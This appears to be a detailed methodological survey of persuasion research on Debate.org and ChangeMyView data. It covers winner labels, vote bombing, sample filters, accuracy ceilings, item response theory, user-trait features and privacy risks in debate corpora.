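The surest way to avoid testing a model on debates it saw in training is to use debates that took place after its training ended. Debate.org has closed, so it can't supply any. CMV can, but a language model may have written some of the replies. Older debates avoid that problem, but the model may have seen them in training. When the result is important, it makes sense to test on both old and new debates and see whether the conclusions agree.

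### The people in the files

Debate.org users chose to publish their opinions and could decide which parts of their profiles were visible, but they did not agree to appear in a permanent research file that links their religion, income and politics to everything they argued and voted for. Any profile information a user later hid or deleted would still be in copies made before then. Now that the site has closed, that user would have to ask everyone who distributes a version of the data to remove it.

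Rescala and colleagues state that the data was anonymized before its release. That reduces the risk of identification, but people can still be identifiable without their names. In principle, the answers to 16 independent yes-or-no questions that each split the users evenly would be enough to single out one person among 45,348, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536. Real opinions are correlated, so it would take more than 16, but profiles could include stances on 48 issues as well as age, education and occupation. To name the person behind a unique profile, someone would still need a second source, such as another website where the same person used the same phrases or mentioned the same details about their life.

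Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024) released another debate dataset, *OpenDebateEvidence*, with more than 3.5 million documents that American high school and college students had used as evidence in debating competitions. They shortened the students' names to protect them, but another column kept the original file names, which often contained the school and both debaters' full surnames. Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, delisted it in late May 2026 because of the personal information. The dataset returned about two months later without 26 of its 45 columns.

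Some of the deleted columns, such as the tournament and round, contained no names. Roush and colleagues removed these two because anyone could use them to find the competitors in published results. They note that all of the information was already public and that debaters had deliberately shared much of it, but they accept that combining scattered records in one searchable table creates a new risk, which they call the "mosaic effect". They left the text of the evidence unchanged, so someone could still match a passage to the public website where students had posted it under their names.

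DDO has a similar weakness. A researcher can remove usernames and profile links, but searching for a distinctive sentence from a debate may still lead to a saved web page or the args.me copy. Unlike the student debaters, many debate.org users wrote under pseudonyms, and some may have been candid because of that.

Leaving part of a profile blank does not fully protect a user's privacy. Lee and colleagues represented each user by the average of the beliefs implied by their votes and debates. When they plotted these averages, Republicans and Democrats formed visibly separate groups, as did Christians and atheists, even though the profiles were used only to colour the points. Someone could therefore reasonably guess the religion of a user who had declined to state it. Malone and colleagues raise concerns about privacy and consent for this reason, and add that a confident but wrong guess can misrepresent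 someone.

Most persuasion studies can reduce these risks without losing much. A study of which debater won does not need voters' profiles, and one that compares religious and non-religious voters does not need their occupations. Researchers can group ages into ranges, report results only for groups of a reasonable size, and paraphrase debates on sensitive subjects when they give examples. They should be especially careful before sending full profiles to a company's model or publishing a new version of the files, because they cannot recall either afterwards. Old copies of CMV need similar care because they may contain posts that their writers have since deleted. Keeping those posts makes the corpus more complete, but researchers rarely have a good reason to quote them.

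## Turning votes into an outcome to predict

A debate in DDO may have a dozen ballots, each with up to six answers. Researchers commonly combine these answers into a winner label in one of three ways, and the choice can change which side wins.

### Three winner labels

On Debate.org itself, the debater with more points across all ballots won. A voter could award 3 points for convincing arguments, 2 for reliable sources, 1 for conduct and 1 for spelling and grammar. Durmus and Cardie also used total points to determine the winner in their 2019 study of successful debaters.

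Researchers who care mainly about the arguments use only the convincingness vote and count the side that more voters found convincing as the winner. A third label is based on the two stance answers, and the winner is the debater who changed more voters' minds.

Suppose five people vote on a debate. Three think Pro made the better arguments but prefer Con on everything else. The other two prefer Con's arguments and mark the rest as ties.

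| Voters | Arguments (3) | Sources (2) | Conduct (1) | Spelling (1) | Points for Pro | Points for Con |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters | Pro | Con | Con | Con | 9 | 12 |
| Two voters | Con | Tie | Tie | Tie | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | | | | 9 | 18 |

Con wins on points, 18 to 9, but Pro wins the convincingness vote, 3 to 2. If one voter moved from Con's side to Pro's and the others kept their stance, Pro also wins on the number of voters moved, 1 to 0.

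Con can win on points because sources, conduct and spelling together are worth 4 points, one more than arguments. Each of the three voters who found Pro more convincing still gave Con more points overall. This also affects studies that predict individual votes. One of Durmus and Cardie's 2018 tasks was to predict which debater a voter gave more points to, and by that measure all five voters in the example sided with Con.

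Real ballots are probably more consistent than these. The criterion for convincing arguments correlated more strongly with total points than any other, partly because it supplies 3 of the 7 points. If two labels disagree on 10 percent of debates, a model that predicts one perfectly will be only 90 percent accurate on the other, so researchers should count the disagreements in the data files before comparing scores across labels.

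Total points is the natural choice for studying success on the site because it determined users' win-loss records. The convincingness vote is better for studying arguments because it leaves out spelling and manners. Stance change comes closest to measuring persuasion, but it is the hardest to use because many debates have no voter who changed sides, and therefore no winner by this measure. Researchers also have to decide whether a voter who went from Con to undecided counts as a success for Pro.

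The number of voters a side converts also depends on how many already agreed with it. If all five voters agree with Pro before the debate, Pro can convert nobody and can at best draw. On Econlib, Caplan makes the same complaint about live debates. One remedy is to compare the share of voters each side converted among those who didn't already agree with it, but with two or three voters per debate those shares are very unstable.

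Stance answers can also be missing from DDO ballots. The simpler ballot, on which voters only chose a winner, has no stance fields. The Soho Forum's app rejects the vote of anyone who voted only once, and Epstein reports that this happens fairly often. The same rule for DDO would count only ballots with both stance answers.

The stance answers have one advantage over those at live debates. Debate.org decided the winner on points, so a voter who wanted to help a friend had reason to manipulate the points but not to lie about a change of mind.

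### Vote bombing and changes to the rules

A voter who wanted Con to win could give Con all 7 points, outweighing two honest voters who each gave Pro 3 points for arguments and marked the rest as ties. Debate.org users called this "vote bombing". They also used the term for any vote that was biased or lacked a proper justification, such as a vote for Pro whose only stated reason was agreement with Pro.

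Changes to debate.org's rules made vote bombing harder. People could vote anonymously at first, but Juggle, the company that ran the site, later ended this and let debaters require a written reason for every vote. Vote bombing seems to have become less common afterward. For a time, users usually responded to a suspect vote with a counter-vote, voting the opposite way to cancel it. The site then let users report votes, and moderators could delete those they judged to be based on personal bias.

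Debaters also had their own defences, some of which Bsh1 and Zaradi describe in their handbook. Under the tournament rules they describe, debaters could not ask for votes by private message unless both had agreed on whom to ask. Bsh1 and Zaradi also suggest admitting only voters with an Elo rating of at least 2,500. This score rises when a user wins debates and falls when they lose, so the threshold would keep out newcomers and accounts that existed only to vote. But they warn that strict criteria can leave a debate with too few eligible voters.

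Reporting, countering and deleting votes did not leave researchers with a clean set. Users disagreed about when a badly explained vote counted as a vote bomb, and some thought that reporting and countering were biased too. Deleted votes presumably do not appear in DDO, so researchers cannot use the corpus to find out how common they were or whether moderators treated both sides alike. The remaining votes also come from periods with different rules, and a vote from 2008 may have faced much less scrutiny than one from 2016.

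Counter-votes are harder to spot because they look like ordinary votes. Suppose three honest voters find Pro more convincing, a fourth user vote-bombs for Con, and a fifth votes for Pro to cancel that vote. The result is 4 to 1 instead of 3 to 0. Pro still leads by three votes, but the debate now appears to have five voters and some disagreement, so it would pass a filter that requires five voters even though only three judged the debate honestly.

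Researchers can measure how much a label depends on any single ballot. A lead of two on the convincingness vote survives the removal of any one voter, but a lead on points is sure to survive only if it is greater than 7. It also helps to repeat the analysis without unexplained ballots that give one side all 7 points, and to compare debates from before and after the rule changes. Some of those one-sided ballots will be sincere, since one debater may have been better at everything, so excluding them tests whether the findings are robust but does not identify cheats.

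### What the filters remove

Most debates in DDO are unsuitable for studying arguments because they have too few votes or too little text. The studies therefore apply strict filters and end up with very different samples.

| Study | Main rules | Debates kept | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and Cardie (2019) | No forfeits; at least 3 rounds; at least 20 sentences per debater in every round; at least 5 voters; no tie on points | 1,635 | 2.1% |
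| *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* | No forfeits; at most 40 sentences per debater in any round; a lead of at least 2 on the convincingness vote | 2,606 | 3.4% |
| Rescala and colleagues | Politics only; at least 300 tokens and 2 complete rounds; neither debater writes over 25% more than the other; at least 3 votes | 833 | 1.1% |
| *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* | Six categories; no forfeits or ties; at least 3 rounds; at least 100 words per side; at least 5 points awarded; a voter who judged at least 10 debates | 6,320 | 8.1% |

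(A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text.) Each rule has a good reason, but each also changes what kind of debate the results apply to.

Voters had no common way to treat forfeits. According to Bsh1 and Zaradi, voters using the 7-point ballot tended to deduct only the conduct point, though others disagreed. On the simpler ballot, voters could only penalise a forfeit by voting against the debater, which many were reluctant to do. Removing debates with forfeits makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many mismatches, since a debater who is losing badly has more reason to give up. The remaining debates are therefore likely to be more evenly matched than the typical one.

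A rule that requires 20 sentences from each debater in every round will exclude many debates in which Con followed the handbook's advice and used round one only to accept the challenge. A program should not treat every round without arguments as a forfeit, because it may be one of these acceptances. It may also be a round that Pro waived under the handbook, which keeps the number of speeches equal by having Pro skip the last round when Con issued the challenge and Pro argued in round one.

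The 40-sentence limit exists because the program that identified argument structure was slow and less accurate on long debates. Under the two length rules, the samples of 1,635 and 2,606 debates overlap only where each side wrote between 20 and 40 sentences in every round. A finding from one sample may therefore not appear in the other simply because the debates differ in length.

Rescala and colleagues required the two debaters to write similar amounts. This prevents a model from doing well just by choosing the longer side, which matters because length was the most useful text feature in some of Durmus and Cardie's tests. However, the sample then provides little evidence about debates in which one person made much more effort. Rescala and colleagues also shortened any debate that exceeded 4,096 tokens by cutting whole rounds from the end. This treats both sides equally, but it means the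 models did not see closing rebuttals that the voters had read.

Requiring a minimum number of voters may favour debates with popular topics, well-known debaters or debaters who asked people to vote. It also makes debates less likely to qualify if the debaters followed the handbook's advice to restrict voting to experienced users. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* requires five points, which is a much weaker rule than requiring five voters because one person can award up to seven points.

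### Close debates

Studies that predict a winner have to drop ties, but they differ on whether to drop narrow wins too. In 2019, Durmus and Cardie removed only exact ties on points, so a single point for spelling could decide a debate. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* also removed debates with a one-vote lead. It calls a lead of two or more votes significant because debates had eight votes on average, but this is not statistical significance. If eight voters each chose a side by coin toss, one side would lead by at least two votes in 73 percent of debates, since the only other possible result is a tie.

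Still, the rule makes labels more reliable. Suppose 60 percent of a debate's potential readers would prefer Pro, but only five of them vote. Con will win the vote about 32 percent of the time by chance. If researchers discard every 3–2 result, Con will win about 21 percent of the debates that remain, but they will have discarded about 58 percent of such debates.

Large margins also make the outcome easier to predict. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* kept only debates with three to five rounds, no forfeits and a lead of more than two votes. The three-round debates in its sample average 10.05 votes, with an average lead of 5.52. If no voters marked a tie, about 77 percent of them chose the winner in these debates, and more than 80 percent did in debates of four and five rounds. A model that scores well on this sample can identify clear wins, but its accuracy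 on close debates could be much lower.

Two published results show how much the choice of label and filters can matter. Durmus and Cardie's 2019 model, which used text features and information about users, reached 71.35 percent accuracy against a majority-class baseline of 57.23 percent. The 2020 study of argument structure tested the same kind of model on its own sample and got 67.41 percent against a baseline of 62.62 percent, so the gain over the baseline fell from 14 points to 5. The label and the filters both changed, and the features may have differed too, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. Still, the comparison is a good reason to test any new model on several labels and filters rather than rely on one accuracy figure.

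### Why titles have to become propositions

A winner label of "Pro" has no clear meaning unless one knows what Pro was defending, and many debate titles do not make this clear. For the DDO debate titled "Abortion", Rescala and colleagues wrote the proposition "Abortion should be illegal", so Pro opposes abortion rights, the reverse of what a reader might expect from the title. They also turned "US Hegemony" into "U.S. hegemony is desirable" and "A Debate On The Electoral College" into "The electoral college should remain unchanged".

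Vague titles were partly a matter of style. Bsh1 and Zaradi explain that they usually shorten the full claim into a catchier title and then state it in full in the first round, so researchers can often find the exact claim in the debate's text.

Misreading which side Pro is on matters most when a model has to predict a voter's stance without seeing the debate. The model may infer the voter's view correctly and still give the wrong answer. Suppose each voter took one of two sides, and a model predicts 70 percent of them correctly when it knows the claim. If it reads the claim backwards in a fifth of the debates, it will be right for only 30 percent of voters in those debates, and its overall accuracy will fall to 62 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30). Judging who argued better depends less on the title, because the arguments usually make the two positions clear.

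Rewriting the labels also matters when researchers combine debates on the same issue. One user might defend "Gay marriage should be legal" and another "Gay marriage should be banned", and both would be labeled Pro. A researcher who wants to know how religious voters respond to arguments for gay marriage first has to reverse the labels in one of the debates.

Rescala and colleagues wrote their 833 propositions by hand. They discarded 199 of the 1,032 debates that passed their other filters because the debates were trolling, were not about politics or could not be expressed as a proposition. Handwritten propositions need checking, because reversing one reverses the meaning of every vote on that debate. The paper lists "Gay Marriage Should Be Legal" as an original title and "Gay marriage and equal rights" as its replacement, but only the first is a proposition, so the two are probably swapped.

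### The text-only ceiling

Some studies predict each voter's answer instead of one outcome per debate. A model that sees only the text has to predict the same answer for every voter on a debate, so it will be wrong about some of them whenever they disagree. The best it can do is predict the majority's answer for each debate.

Take three debates with five votes each, which split 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0. A model that picks the right side in all three will match 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 of the 15 votes, so no text-only model can exceed 80 percent on them. In general, if debate d has pₔ votes for Pro and cₔ for Con, the ceiling is

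ceiling = Σ max(pₔ, cₔ) / Σ (pₔ + cₔ)

where both sums run over all the debates. Durmus and Cardie published ceilings for the four sets of votes in their 2018 study.

| What the model predicts | Debates | Majority-class baseline | Best text-only model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the voter's mind | Religion | 56.10% | 65.37% | 92.86% |
| Who changed the voter's mind | All categories | 57.31% | 61.01% | 95.77% |
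| Who received more points from the voter | Politics | 50.91% | 59.60% | 75.35% |
| Who received more points from the voter | All categories | 51.75% | 56.88% | 74.53% |

The text-only model for religious debates has the highest accuracy, at 65.37 percent, but it closes only a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The model for political debates closes 36 percent of its gap, even though its accuracy is almost six points lower. This ceiling does not apply to a model that also uses the voter's traits, because such a model can make different predictions for different voters.

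A debate with only one vote can't contain a disagreement, so it always contributes 100 percent to the ceiling. The tasks about changed minds had such narrow rules for including voters that many debates probably contributed only one or two voters. A ceiling of 95.77 percent therefore doesn't show that the text almost determines who persuades whom. The ceilings for points are lower at least partly because that task included voters who did not change their minds, which left more voters per debate who could disagree.

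One way to deal with this is to report the ceiling separately for debates with two, three, four and more voters. Another is to calculate the ceiling that random voting would produce, which can be surprisingly high.

### Agreement with a majority that includes one's own vote

Imagine that three voters each toss a coin to decide between Pro and Con. There are eight equally likely results. In two of them all three voters agree, and in the other six the vote splits 2–1. The number of votes that match the majority, out of the 24 in total, is therefore

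2 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 18

or 75 percent. The voters appear to agree with the majority most of the time, even though the debate had no effect on any of them. This happens because each voter's own ballot helps to decide what the majority is. With five voters the figure is still 69 percent. If we instead compare each of the three voters with the other two, and leave out cases where those two disagree, the figure falls to 50 percent, as it should for coin tosses.

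This matters when researchers use voters' agreement with the majority as a measure of human performance. Rescala and colleagues compare GPT-4's 60.50 percent with a human benchmark of 60.69 percent calculated this way. When describing their method, they say they compared each vote with a verdict based on all the votes, but in the results section they say they compared it with the remaining votes.

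The difference matters because the debates averaged just under six votes each. Six voters choosing at random between Pro, Con and a tie would agree with the most common answer about 54 percent of the time if their own votes counted towards it, or 66 percent if they never chose a tie. So 60.69 percent could reflect very little real agreement under the first method, but would be well above what random voting produces under the second.

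The first method would also make the comparison unfair to GPT-4, because the majority includes each voter's own vote but not GPT-4's answer. A fairer test is to remove one voter at a time, work out the majority among the rest, and measure how often the voter and GPT-4 each agree with it. When the remaining voters are evenly split, the test needs a tie rule that treats the voter and GPT-4 the same way.

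### Modelling voters and arguments together

Majority labels discard information about who voted. If three liberals prefer Pro and two conservatives prefer Con, the debate's label is a win for Pro. With one more conservative and one fewer liberal, the same debate could be a win for Con. Item response theory can keep this information.

In the simplest version used in educational testing, the Rasch model, the probability that student i answers question j correctly is

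P(yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(αᵢ − βⱼ)

where α is the student's ability, β is the difficulty of the question, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the student has a 50 percent chance. Nobody observes α or β directly. The model finds the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers.

For DDO, *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* uses a version with two numbers for each argument:

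P(yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(αᵢφⱼ − βⱼ)

Here i is a voter, j is an argument, meaning everything one debater wrote in a debate, and y is 1 if the voter gave that debater more points than the opponent. The value α places the voter on a scale that often turns out to be political. The value φ, which the study calls polarity, measures how strongly the argument appeals to one end of that scale over the other. The value β measures how hard the argument is for voters in general to accept, so a low β means broad appeal.

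Suppose one voter has an α of 1 and another has an α of −1. An argument with φ = 1.5 and β = 0 has an 82 percent chance of winning the first voter and an 18 percent chance of winning the second. Another argument, with φ = 0.2 and β = −1, has a 77 percent chance with the first and a 69 percent chance with the second. If the audience consists mostly of people like the first voter, both arguments will usually win, and a majority label cannot distinguish them. Item response theory can, because it uses each voter's responses to other debates.

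The study calculates φ and β from features of the debater and the text, such as writing style and the debater's stances on the big issues, so it can make predictions about arguments that nobody has voted on yet. It cannot make predictions for a new voter, because α depends on that person's earlier votes.

Chance accuracy is 50 percent, since each debate has one winning side and one losing side. A model that used only style reached 56.1 percent, one that used the words of the text reached 58.1 percent, and one that used the debater's stances on the big issues reached 61.1 percent. Combining stances with style gave the best result, 62.6 percent. Removing β, which represents general appeal, lowered that model's accuracy to 60.4 percent, so most of its gain over chance came from matching arguments to voters.

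The estimated voter positions also make sense, since liberals and conservatives formed clearly separate groups on the α scale even though the model had no access to voters' profiles. The features that indicated polarity were mostly political, such as the debater's support for gay marriage or a progressive tax, while those that indicated general appeal had more to do with style. For example, exclamation marks indicated lower appeal, and debaters whose best sentence scored highly on a separate measure of argument quality tended to be more popular. Few features strongly indicated both polarity and general appeal.

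These gains are modest, and the method needs people who voted often. The 1,131 voters in the study are 2.5 percent of the users in DDO. The method also models each debater separately, so a mediocre argument against a very weak opponent may appear persuasive. Because it uses total points, a voter who found Pro more convincing can still count as a success for Con, as in the example with five voters. Using the convincingness vote as y would avoid this without changing the rest of the model.

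The study split its data into training and test sets by argument. Each ballot produces two mirrored results, because a voter who gave Pro more points necessarily gave Con fewer. If the two sides of a debate end up in different sets, the training data will contain the answers to some of the test questions. Anyone who repeats the study would be safer keeping both sides of a debate in the same set.

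## Adding the traits of voters and debaters

Item response theory places voters on a scale by how they voted, so it only works for people who voted often. With user profiles, a researcher can compare what a voter and a debater declared about themselves and make a prediction even for someone who voted once.

### From profiles to numbers

The simplest way to encode a trait is an indicator, a variable that is 1 if the voter and the debater gave the same answer and 0 otherwise. Durmus and Cardie (2018) used indicators for political and religious ideology. If an atheist votes on a debate between an atheist and a Christian, the religion indicator is 1 for the atheist debater and 0 for the Christian.

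For the 48 big issues, the researchers turned each answer into a one-hot vector, a list of four numbers with a 1 in the position for the answer given and 0 everywhere else. The positions stood for pro, con, no opinion and undecided, in that order, so "con" became 0100. Joining the 48 vectors gives 192 numbers per user. "Not saying" had no code, and the study left out anyone who had chosen it on any of the issues.

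Two such lists can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here is an invented example with three issues.

| User | Abortion | Death penalty | Gay marriage | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Con | Pro | Undecided | 0100 1000 0001 |
| Debater A | Con | Pro | Pro | 0100 1000 1000 |
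| Debater B | Con | Con | Undecided | 0100 0100 0001 |

The voter and debater A both have a 1 in two positions, so u · v is 2. Each vector contains three 1s and has a length of √3, so the similarity is 2 / (√3 × √3), or 0.67. With this encoding, cosine similarity is the share of issues on which two people gave the same answer.

Debater B also scores 0.67, although B contradicts the voter on the death penalty, whereas A merely has an opinion on gay marriage where the voter has none. Coding pro as 1, con as −1 and undecided as 0 would separate the two debaters, giving the voter a similarity of 0.82 with A and 0 with B. However, this coding treats "undecided" and "no opinion" as the same answer.

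A person's answers on the big issues reveal much of their ideology. Durmus and Cardie used only these answers to predict whether each of 740 users identified as conservative or liberal, with 92.43 percent accuracy against a baseline of 57.70 percent. For 1,501 atheists and Christians, the accuracy was 82.81 percent against a baseline of 52.70 percent. Declared ideology and answers on the big issues therefore overlap, especially in politics. Elbouanani and colleagues use this overlap, combining the two to estimate each debater's political orientation.

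### Who moved the voter, and who got the points

Durmus and Cardie set two prediction tasks. Task 1 used debates between people of different religious ideologies, and voters who shared one debater's ideology and had changed their stance. The model had to predict which debater had changed the voter's stance. Task 2 used debates between a conservative and a liberal, and voters who were also one or the other but had not necessarily changed their minds. The model had to predict which debater each voter gave more points to.

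For both tasks they used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They trained it on traits alone, on language features alone (such as length, politeness and exclamation marks), and on the two together. The table shows the best combination they found in each case.

| Task | Debates | Baseline | Traits | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
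| 1. Who changed the voter's mind | Religion | 56.10% | 65.37% | 65.37% | 66.42% |
| 1. Who changed the voter's mind | All categories | 57.31% | 62.97% | 61.01% | 65.74% |
| 2. Who received more points | Politics | 50.91% | 80.40% | 59.60% | 81.81% |
| 2. Who received more points | All categories | 51.75% | 73.96% | 56.88% | 75.20% |

The best single trait for predicting votes was matching religion in religious debates and matching ideology in political debates. Every debate in Task 2 had one conservative and one liberal, so a model with only matching ideology can do little except predict that voters will prefer the debater who shares their ideology, as about four in five did.

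Durmus and Cardie concluded that prior beliefs matter more than language in predicting which debater succeeds. They had expected traits to matter most when the topic matched the ideology. Consistent with this, both trait scores are higher for the matching category than for all debates together.

### Do prior beliefs outweigh language?

The evidence for that conclusion comes mostly from Task 2, which does not measure persuasion. Suppose a conservative opposes gun control, reads a debate about it, still opposes it and gives the conservative debater three points for arguments. The trait model predicts this voter's choice correctly, even though the debate did not change the voter's mind. A useful extra baseline would predict the points only from the side the voter agreed with before the debate. If it did about as well as ideology, the 80.40 percent would mostly reflect people giving points to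 debaters they already agree with.

Task 2 also puts language at a disadvantage. On political debates, a model that uses only the text can score at most 75.35 percent, about five points less than the model given the voter's ideology scored. This limit accounts for about a quarter of the 21-point gap between traits and language. The rest could be because the text matters less, or because counts of questions and exclamation marks are a poor measure of what a debater wrote.

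Task 1 does measure persuasion, but the advantage of traits over language almost disappears there. The two tie on religious debates, and traits lead by two points across all categories. Combining them on religious debates raises accuracy by only about one percentage point, and that gain depends on which language features are included. Adding the whole of the best language set to the traits lowered accuracy to 64.37 percent.

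Better measures of the text can change how much user traits add to prediction. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* used a model to sort sentences into types, such as facts, value judgements and personal testimony, and to find which sentences support which. Logistic regression with the older language features and argument structure predicted the convincingness vote with 70.48 percent accuracy, and adding user features left it at 70.44 percent. A neural network given the text itself reached 75.29 percent without argument structure and 77.28 percent with it. The outcome is one label per debate, which averages out differences between voters and leaves less for traits to explain. Still, the older language features clearly missed a lot of useful information in the text.

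Another difficulty is that debaters' beliefs influence which side they take. A Christian debater, for example, will usually argue that God exists. A Christian voter who moves to that side may be responding to the debater's religion, to the conclusion, or to an argument that appeals to Christians. Shared religion would predict the vote in all three cases.

Separating these explanations requires people of different ideologies to defend the same position. Elbouanani and colleagues did this with simulated speakers and language models as listeners. In one example, a left-wing and a right-wing speaker both oppose a tax increase, the first because it burdens workers and the second because the state is overreaching. The models were still more receptive to left-leaning speakers when the position was the same. This finding is limited to models, but researchers could look for a similar comparison in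 DDO by selecting debates in which someone argued against the usual view of their own group. There may be too few such debates for a reliable answer.

### What one can know before a debate

Durmus and Cardie (2019) predicted who won on points with 68.43 percent accuracy from user features alone, 60.28 percent from language features alone, and 71.35 percent from both together. The user features fell into four groups, and some would not be available to someone making a forecast.

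| User features | What they measure | Available before the vote? | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past wins | Share of earlier debates the debater won | Yes | 65.78% |
| Experience | Number of earlier debates | Yes | 63.54% |
| Social network | Earlier comments and votes linking the debater to other users | Yes | 62.93% |
| Similarity to the audience | Voters who share the debater's traits and opinions | No | 62.52% |

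Similarity to the audience depends on who voted, which nobody knows until voting ends, so it is reasonable to use it to explain a result but not to forecast one. Forecasters could instead estimate the likely voters from a debater's earlier audiences. The study reports no score for the other three groups combined, so the accuracy of a true forecast is unknown. It should be at least about 66 percent, because a model using only past wins reaches that.

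The win ratio shown on Debate.org profiles also had a timing problem, because it covered the user's whole career, including the debate being predicted and all later ones. Durmus and Cardie avoided this by counting only earlier debates. The ratio also left out ties. An example profile in Durmus's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation* (2021), lists 225 wins, 48 losses and 23 ties with a ratio of 82.42 percent, but the user won 76 percent of all 296 debates.

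Unlike a voter's religion, a debater's past wins may reflect how well they write, and the same skill may win the next debate. If simple text features miss that skill, the debater's record can still give a model information about it. The higher score for user features therefore doesn't show that good writing matters less than reputation.

Durmus and Cardie argue that language features and user traits complement each other, noting that the model using language features correctly predicted 44 percent of the debates that the model using user traits got wrong. This is weak evidence, since a coin toss would get about half of those debates right. The rise in accuracy from 68.43 to 71.35 percent is better evidence that language features help prediction.

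The dissertation also examines success over a debater's whole time on the site, and here language is a better predictor. Durmus formed 2,154 pairs of users who had taken part in the same number of debates. In each pair, one user won at least 70 percent of their later debates and the other won at most 30 percent, and the task was to pick the successful one. Predictions based on how well the debaters' traits matched those of their voters had an F1 score of 59.44 percent, compared with 63.63 percent for early success and 72.64 percent for the debaters' own language. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) Text from many debates probably gives more information about a writer than text from one.

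Features of the network formed by who voted on whose debates scored 70.20 percent. In 957 pairs where both users had started badly, these features scored 69.65 percent, against 64.24 percent for language. Durmus found that successful users were more active on the site overall. That might have taught them what its voters liked, or winning might have encouraged them to stay. Anyone who reuses such features for forecasting should calculate them only from activity before the debates being forecast.

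### Undecided voters and voters who switched

Moving from undecided to Pro is a different change from moving from Con to Pro, and Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019) studied the two separately in *Persuasion of the Undecided*. They found 4,360 votes by people undecided before the debate who chose a side afterwards, and 2,642 by people who switched sides. The task was again to predict which debater had convinced the voter.

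They added traits to those in the 2018 study, including gender, with a separate category for users who did not state it. They also added "decidedness", the number of big issues on which the voter had taken a side, and "persuadability", the share of the voter's other debates in the training data after which the voter had changed stance.

| Features | Undecided voters | Voters who switched |
|---|---|---|
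| Majority-class baseline | 57.43% | 59.42% |
| Traits | 61.47% | 61.54% |
| Language | 66.95% | 66.65% |
| Both | 69.01% | 67.22% |

Language did better than traits in both groups, the opposite of the 2018 conclusion. Longpré and colleagues suspect that this is because they used debates from all categories, whereas the big issues mostly concern politics and religion. But the 2018 study also reported results for all categories, and traits did slightly better there too. How the studies chose their voters may explain the reversal more fully. In 2018, every debate had two debaters with different ideologies and every voter shared one of them, so the matching indicator always pointed to one side. Without that rule, many voters will share an ideology with both debaters or neither, and the indicator cannot help predict their votes.

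Adding traits to language raised accuracy by 2.1 points for undecided voters, or about 90 more correct predictions, and by 0.6 points for those who switched, or about 15 more. This somewhat supports the study's claim that traits matter more for the undecided. Longpré and colleagues point to research on elections in which undecided voters had unspoken leanings that predicted their eventual choice, so people without a stated view may not judge the text alone.

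Another, simpler possibility is that two patterns among switchers partly cancel out. Anyone who switched to Pro must have started on Con's side. If traits usually predict where people start, then many switchers moved away from the side their traits would suggest, while others returned to it. Longpré and colleagues did not include voters' starting sides in the model's input, and for switchers they could not have done so without revealing the answer.

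Their other claim, that content matters more to undecided voters and style to those who switched, rests on very small differences. Removing citations, references to the opponent and swear words from the full model for undecided voters raised its accuracy from 69.01 to 69.17 percent, or about seven votes out of 4,360. With differences that small, a new random split of the data could easily produce a different list of useful features.

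### Traits inferred from Reddit histories

CMV users don't declare their traits in profiles, but they often have long posting histories elsewhere on Reddit. *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness* (Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues, 2020) used these histories to estimate three characteristics.

They inferred a person's interests from the forums where that person posted, grouping the forums into 720 topics and then condensing those into five numbers. For beliefs, they found every mention of something with a Wikipedia article and scored whether the sentence around it was positive or negative. For personality, they ran the first 1,000 words a person had posted through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories associated with different traits.

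The first test was to predict whether a reply had earned a delta. It paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one of similar length from the same discussion, so that a model could not succeed by picking the longer reply. On the new collection, personality features gave 60.5 percent accuracy, the words of the text 57.7 percent and all features together 61.1 percent. On Tan and colleagues' older corpus, personality features gave 61.8 percent, but features comparing the reply's wording with the original post's gave 70 percent. The advantage of inferred traits therefore does not hold for every corpus and text model.

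Personality was more useful for predicting whether a poster would change their view at all, a task on which text alone had done little better than chance. Predictions from personality had an AUC of 0.62 on the new collection and 0.64 on the old one, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for predictions from the words of the post. Each of the Big Five traits correlated only weakly with resistance to persuasion (between −0.07 and 0.08), and Al-Khatib and colleagues suggest that only a complex combination of traits is predictive.

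Because an inferred trait summarizes other things the person wrote, the result shows that a person's earlier writing helps predict whether they will change their mind. It does not necessarily show that personality is the reason, since the word counts could also reflect age, education or the forums where the person spent time. Lukin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving their readers a personality test.

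More recent work uses a language model to select what to extract from a user's history. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, point out that a poster may have hundreds of earlier posts and comments, most of them irrelevant to the opinion under discussion. For a post about healthcare, their system might search the history for signs of whether the user puts individual autonomy above collective benefit. It then writes a short profile from what it finds. They trained it to favor searches and profiles that led to correct predictions of deltas.

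With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, as the predictor, Park and colleagues' profiles raised the F1 score from 33 percent to 47 percent. With GPT-4o mini, they raised it from 25 percent to 28 percent. Profiles made by more general methods sometimes lowered the score, in GPT-4o mini's case to between 8 and 11 percent. Some of these changes may only reflect how readily a model predicts a delta, which affects F1 but not AUC. With Park and colleagues' profiles, Llama's AUC rose only from 0.65 to 0.68, and GPT-4o mini's fell slightly.

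### Predicting beliefs from a profile

Traits may predict votes simply because they predict what people already believe. Malone and colleagues measured this more directly by leaving out the arguments. They tested nine open models, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 26,852 statements. The table gives the average macro F1 score by the user information given to the models, for all topics and for six of the 23 categories.

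| Topic | Statements | Nothing | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 26,852 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
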